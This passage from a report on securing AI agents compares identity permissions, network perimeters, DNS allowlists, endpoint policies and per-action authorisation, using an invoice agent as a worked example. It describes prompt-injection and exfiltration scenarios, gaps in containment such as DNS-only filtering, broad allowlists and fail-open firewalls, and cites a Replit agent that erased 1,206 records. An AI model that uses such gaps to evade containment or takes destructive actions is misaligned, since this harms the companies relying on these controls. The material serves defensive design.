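In June 2026 Google extended these rules to agents. A rule can now apply to an individual agent or depend on which tool the agent is calling (Bhangale, 2026, *Securing agentic AI with perimeter guardrails*). For example, a rule could let an agent read from Google Workspace but not send mail through it. A rule can also check whether a tool is read-only, though a read-only tool can still leak data.

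In Bhangale's example, an attacker gets a data-processing agent to copy a table from BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, to an unauthorised project. The firewall allows the request because it looks like ordinary encrypted traffic to BigQuery, and IAM allows it because the agent's account has permission. The perimeter blocks it because the destination project is outside the perimeter.

In another of Bhangale's examples, a perimeter blocks a hijacked agent from sending data to an external webhook. This example is less convincing because, according to Google Cloud's documentation, a perimeter doesn't block third-party services on the internet. It may hold for agents on Google's Agent Platform, because putting that platform inside a perimeter also shuts off public internet access. A company running an agent on its own virtual machine should assume that it also needs a firewall or proxy.

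### How each layer protects the other

A firewall can't restrict an agent that a developer deploys on a network without it, but IAM rules can prevent such deployments. AWS's *Use IAM condition keys with AgentCore VPC settings* gives a rule that blocks requests to create or change an agent unless they specify a subnet (a section of a private network) and a security group. Another rule blocks requests that specify a subnet not on an approved list.

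The company needs both rules. If it only required a private network, a developer could choose one with an open route to the internet. If it only checked subnets against a list, a request for public mode would pass, because there would be no subnet to check.

AWS also suggests service control policies that stop anyone from creating a private network without a DNS firewall. The invoice agent can't change a network anyway, since its role allows only three operations. An agent that sets up servers for developers may need permission to create networks. Its role should therefore explicitly deny changes to firewall rules, routes and endpoint policies, so that the agent can't remove its own restrictions.

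Network rules can also protect permissions. A service control policy can refuse requests that the company's principals make from outside its networks. If someone copies the invoice agent's temporary credential to a machine outside those networks, AWS rejects requests made with it, even if the credential has 40 minutes left before it expires. The policy needs an exception for AWS services that act on the company's behalf from AWS's own networks. It also doesn't prevent misuse from the agent's own machine. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code running there can obtain the role's credentials.

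A stronger arrangement gives the agent no credentials for making changes. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The agent can connect only to a name resolver, an agent gateway and the model, so it cannot reach the interface that controls the machines. Tool servers behind the gateway hold the credentials and make any changes. The network rule therefore forces every change through a permission check, which Saltzer and Schroeder called complete mediation. Code that the agent writes runs in a separate sandbox, typically with no outside connection. If a task needs the internet, the traffic needs approval and goes through a proxy that inspects it.

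AWS's *Network connectivity patterns for agents deployed on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime* describes close to the strictest isolation possible for a hosted agent. The agent's network has no internet connection. The agent reaches its software, storage and logs through private endpoints, and each additional AWS service it uses needs its own endpoint. AWS authorises the requests on nearly every remaining path, so endpoint policies can cover most of the agent's traffic. Name lookups are the exception and, as Gebala's test showed, need a DNS firewall.

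The layers are never completely independent, since the same administrators usually configure both. In Silverlock's model, the tool checks and the network rules share a record of what the task may still do. Silverlock recommends that the system refuse requests whenever that record is unavailable, because a fault in it could otherwise weaken both layers.

### AWS's sample design for coding agents

AWS publishes a sample platform for coding agents that work without supervision. Each agent copies a code repository, edits it, runs the tests and proposes the changes for a person to review. The agent works in a small virtual machine that the platform destroys when the task ends.

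AWS's *Network architecture* puts these machines in private subnets. Private endpoints carry traffic to AWS services, including the one that supplies the model. All other traffic leaves through a single shared internet connection. A security group permits only encrypted web traffic, but to any address. A DNS firewall supplies the domain allowlist, which covers GitHub, AWS and two package registries (public libraries of downloadable code).

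The allowlist starts in observation mode, which logs lookups of unlisted domains but doesn't block them. AWS advises running it this way for one to two weeks of real use, adding any missing domains, and then turning on blocking. Until an administrator turns on blocking, an agent can post to an unlisted domain and the allowlist will only log the lookup. AWS's *Compute*, a later description of the same platform, still describes the allowlist as being in observation mode.

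AWS estimates that the network layer costs about $145 to $150 a month. Seven private endpoints across two data-centre zones account for $102 of this, and the shared internet connection for $32. The DNS firewall costs less than a dollar, so the main expense of filtering is the staff time spent learning what the agents need.

*Network architecture* is candid about what this leaves open:

- The DNS firewall checks only name lookups, so it can't block a connection that doesn't need one. AWS considers this acceptable for a confused agent but not for a sophisticated attacker. Its stronger firewall would close the gap for about $274 a month per endpoint, nearly twice the cost of the whole existing layer.
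- All agents share one allowlist. If one project needs an extra domain, every agent on the platform can reach it.
- Some entries are broad. The GitHub entries include a domain where users publish their own pages, and the AWS entry covers the whole of `amazonaws.com`.
- If the DNS firewall fails, lookups go through unfiltered. AWS chose this so that an outage would not ruin sessions that can last eight hours.

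According to AWS's *Security*, the platform's policy engine checks tool calls before they run, and all calls are denied if the engine is unavailable. The engine also blocks destructive commands and stops agents assigned to review code from editing files. A separate monitor can pause or end a session that makes more than 50 calls a minute, costs over $10 or fails more than five times in a row.

The permissions are broader than the stated design goal. *Security* describes the worst case as limited to one branch in one repository, but it also lists as a limitation that a single GitHub token covers every repository. The platform keeps the token out of the model's context but passes it to the machine where the agent runs. The tool checks may still restrict the agent to one repository. AWS plans to replace the token with short-lived tokens for each task. Meanwhile, human review keeps bad changes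 out of the main code because the agent can't merge its own proposals.

Neither *Network architecture* nor *Compute* mentions an endpoint policy that checks who owns a bucket. Because the allowlist includes all of AWS, it can't keep an agent from copying private code to a stranger's bucket. A company adopting the sample could add an ownership check to the S3 endpoint, a type of endpoint that AWS provides free.

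### Four requests by the invoice agent

Suppose the invoice agent has the role and outbound policy from earlier sections, plus the endpoint policy above with an exception for AgentCore's software. The table shows what happens to four requests the agent should not make.

| Request | Execution role | Domain allowlist | Endpoint policy | Mail gateway | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an invoice | Denies | Would allow, since the agent needs S3 | Allows | Not involved | Blocked by the role |
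| Post an invoice's text to an unknown site | Not involved | Denies | Not involved | Not involved | Blocked by the proxy |
| Copy an invoice to another organisation's bucket | Denies | Would allow, since the domain is the same | Denies | Not involved | Blocked by the role and the endpoint policy |
| Mail an invoice's details to the wrong recipient | Not involved | Allows, since the gateway is approved | Not involved | Uses the address in the supplier's record | Goes to the supplier on record |

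Only the role's permissions block the deletion. The endpoint policy allows the request because the caller and the bucket both belong to the company. If a developer later gave the role every S3 permission, the deletion would succeed. Replacing `s3:*` in the endpoint policy with only the operations the agent needs would block the deletion even after such a careless change.

Suppose the agent has no tool for posting to an unknown site, so it writes a script to do it. A direct connection fails because the machine has no direct route to the internet. If the script tries the proxy instead, the proxy refuses any site that isn't on its list. Neither attempt sends AWS a request to authorise, so IAM never evaluates the post. The rule that forces the agent into an approved subnet still matters, because neither barrier would exist if the agent ran in public mode.

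The copy to another organisation's bucket fails because the agent's role can't upload to S3. The role alone wouldn't stop the copy if someone later gave it permission to upload to any bucket, or if the agent used an outsider's credentials, which the role's permissions don't restrict. The endpoint policy blocks the copy in both cases.

Network controls help least with the misdirected mail. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues that agents need filters at both the network and application levels because an approved messaging service reaches both harmless and hostile recipients. Here, the company's mail gateway is the application-level filter. If the company used Amazon's mail service instead, AWS could check recipients through an IAM condition. An ownership check would not help, because the resource in the request is the company's own sending domain and the recipient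 isn't an AWS resource.

*Environment Steering* (2026) makes a strong case for checking the recipient rather than the message text. If the user's task names the destination and the system enforces it, private data can't reach an attacker's address, whatever the message contains. Scanning the text is fragile and can block a legitimate message that includes a protected value. When the address has to come from a document, the paper's design requires it to match a source the task points to, and the system screens that source for injected instructions.

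That reasoning assumes the attacker is not an approved recipient. If Acme puts malicious instructions in an invoice that cause the agent to include Birch's balance in its reply, the recipient check will let the reply go to Acme. Only the fixed questions and the clerk's review guard against that.

### The argument over where to start

Few companies can introduce all these controls at once. Security vendors disagree about which should come first, and most recommend starting with the one they sell.

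Okta and Ping Identity, which sell identity software, would start with identity. Okta argues that as agents take over business processes, "every risk becomes an identity problem". Okta cites an agent at Replit, a coding platform, that erased 1,206 executive records from a live database in July 2025. A network filter that let the agent reach the database would also have let the deletion through. Ping Identity's *Beyond the AI Agent Hype* (2026) adds that shared accounts and long-lived keys make an agent's activity hard to restrict and investigate.

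Starting with identity permissions adds almost no delay, because cloud services already check permissions on every request. Most of the burden is upkeep, since somebody has to update each role as the agent's job changes, and a role that is too narrow blocks legitimate work. Identity permissions also don't stop an agent from posting data to an unknown website.

*Faramesh* (2026) raises a different objection. Identity systems determine who may use a resource, but an agent's identity stays the same while the meaning of its actions changes. The invoice agent's role allows both a correct finding and a false one. *Faramesh* still considers identity controls necessary for authentication and broad access limits. Even Okta has moved some way towards this view, writing in a separate article that companies can't rely on identity and coarse access control alone and need permissions that change with the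 task.

Network vendors would begin by closing connections. Portnox's *Network-Layer, Not Everywhere-Layer* argues that the network sets the outer boundary for every other control, so it limits the damage before those controls act. Aviatrix, which sells cloud network security, says that a rule already in force limits a compromised agent immediately, whereas a security team needs time to respond. The allowlist result in *Silent Egress* supports this approach, but only for a site that is plainly not on the list.

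Fixed network rules are also fast. Surapani and colleagues put both firewall checks and database permission checks at microseconds. Keeping the rules up to date is the larger burden. *Caging the Agents* describes giving each group of healthcare agents its own list of allowed destinations, and reports that the addresses behind approved domains kept changing and that developers needed temporary exceptions. AWS says that maintaining allowlists by hand has traditionally been complex and slow, and sells a feature that drafts them from traffic logs. Someone still has to review the draft, because it would include any unwanted destinations the agent had already been contacting.

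*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes an internal Google model that checks each action, on the grounds that permission to use an application is too coarse a unit. In the paper's example, an agent called SalesGenie has access to sales reports and tries to open a confidential strategy document. The older system allows this because the agent and the user both have valid identities and can use the application. The new system compares the document's sensitivity with the user's current work, finds no match, and asks the user to confirm the request and get approval from the document's owners.

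Fixed rules set the minimum restrictions in this model, and AI reasoning can add to them but not remove them. SANS, which sells security training, reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that attackers will sometimes get past content inspection. It says a proxy should therefore authorise each action the agent then attempts.

The delay a check adds depends on what it involves. *aiAuthZ* took between 0.008 and 0.026 milliseconds to apply its rules locally, compared with a reported median of 53 milliseconds for a rival system that consulted a cloud registry. Surapani and colleagues estimate that judging whether an action fits the task takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. At 100 milliseconds each, checks on 200 tool calls would add 20 seconds to the invoice agent's evening run, too little to matter. Google, by contrast, says it has to authorise tens of millions of machine actions per second.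 Its model therefore computes facts about people, documents and assignments in advance.

Surapani and colleagues suggest letting familiar actions through quickly and examining unusual ones more slowly. An attacker might then flood the slow check with borderline requests until legitimate work stalled. The rules for sorting requests would also have to be reliable, because a dangerous action sent down the fast path would get little scrutiny.

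Checking each action can also block legitimate work. Silverlock acknowledges that removing permissions after an agent reads protected data will stop harmless actions too, especially while the data categories are broad. The system can use its logs to propose better limits for future tasks, but a person has to approve them. Repeated refusals alone are poor evidence that a permission is needed, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine.

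Silverlock's employer, Cloudflare, sells the network and computing services on which a company could run such a system. Google has products for every approach in this debate, including VPC Service Controls, which Bhangale calls a "mandatory safety net". It also has a gateway that can apply IAM rules to an agent's connections with tools and other agents, according to Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM*. *Beyond Zero* reports no measurements of blocked attacks or interrupted work, but Google has promised implementation data in later papers. Google says industry adoption of continuous authorisation is in its early stages.

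None of these sources compares the results of starting with different controls, so their recommendations about what to do first are arguments rather than findings. The sources also address different risks. Okta's Replit case involves a deletion, *Silent Egress* covers a leak, and the SalesGenie case involves an agent that only tried to read something outside the user's work.

AWS suggests starting with the DNS firewall and threat detection, because customers can turn them on quickly, and then adding perimeter policies and a full network firewall. This order makes sense for preventing leaks, the subject of AWS's advice, but it includes no step for restricting what an agent may delete.

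For the invoice agent, the company should probably write the narrow role first. The agent's job is stable enough to describe in two rules, and limiting what it can read reduces every possible leak. The free endpoint policy can come next, while the company logs outgoing traffic to learn which sites to allow before blocking the rest. The mail gateway takes more work to build, so a clerk should send the messages until it is ready. A coding agent that works only on public code has fewer secrets to leak, so its owner could reasonably begin with the code host's permissions, to keep the agent from deleting a colleague's branch or merging its own changes.
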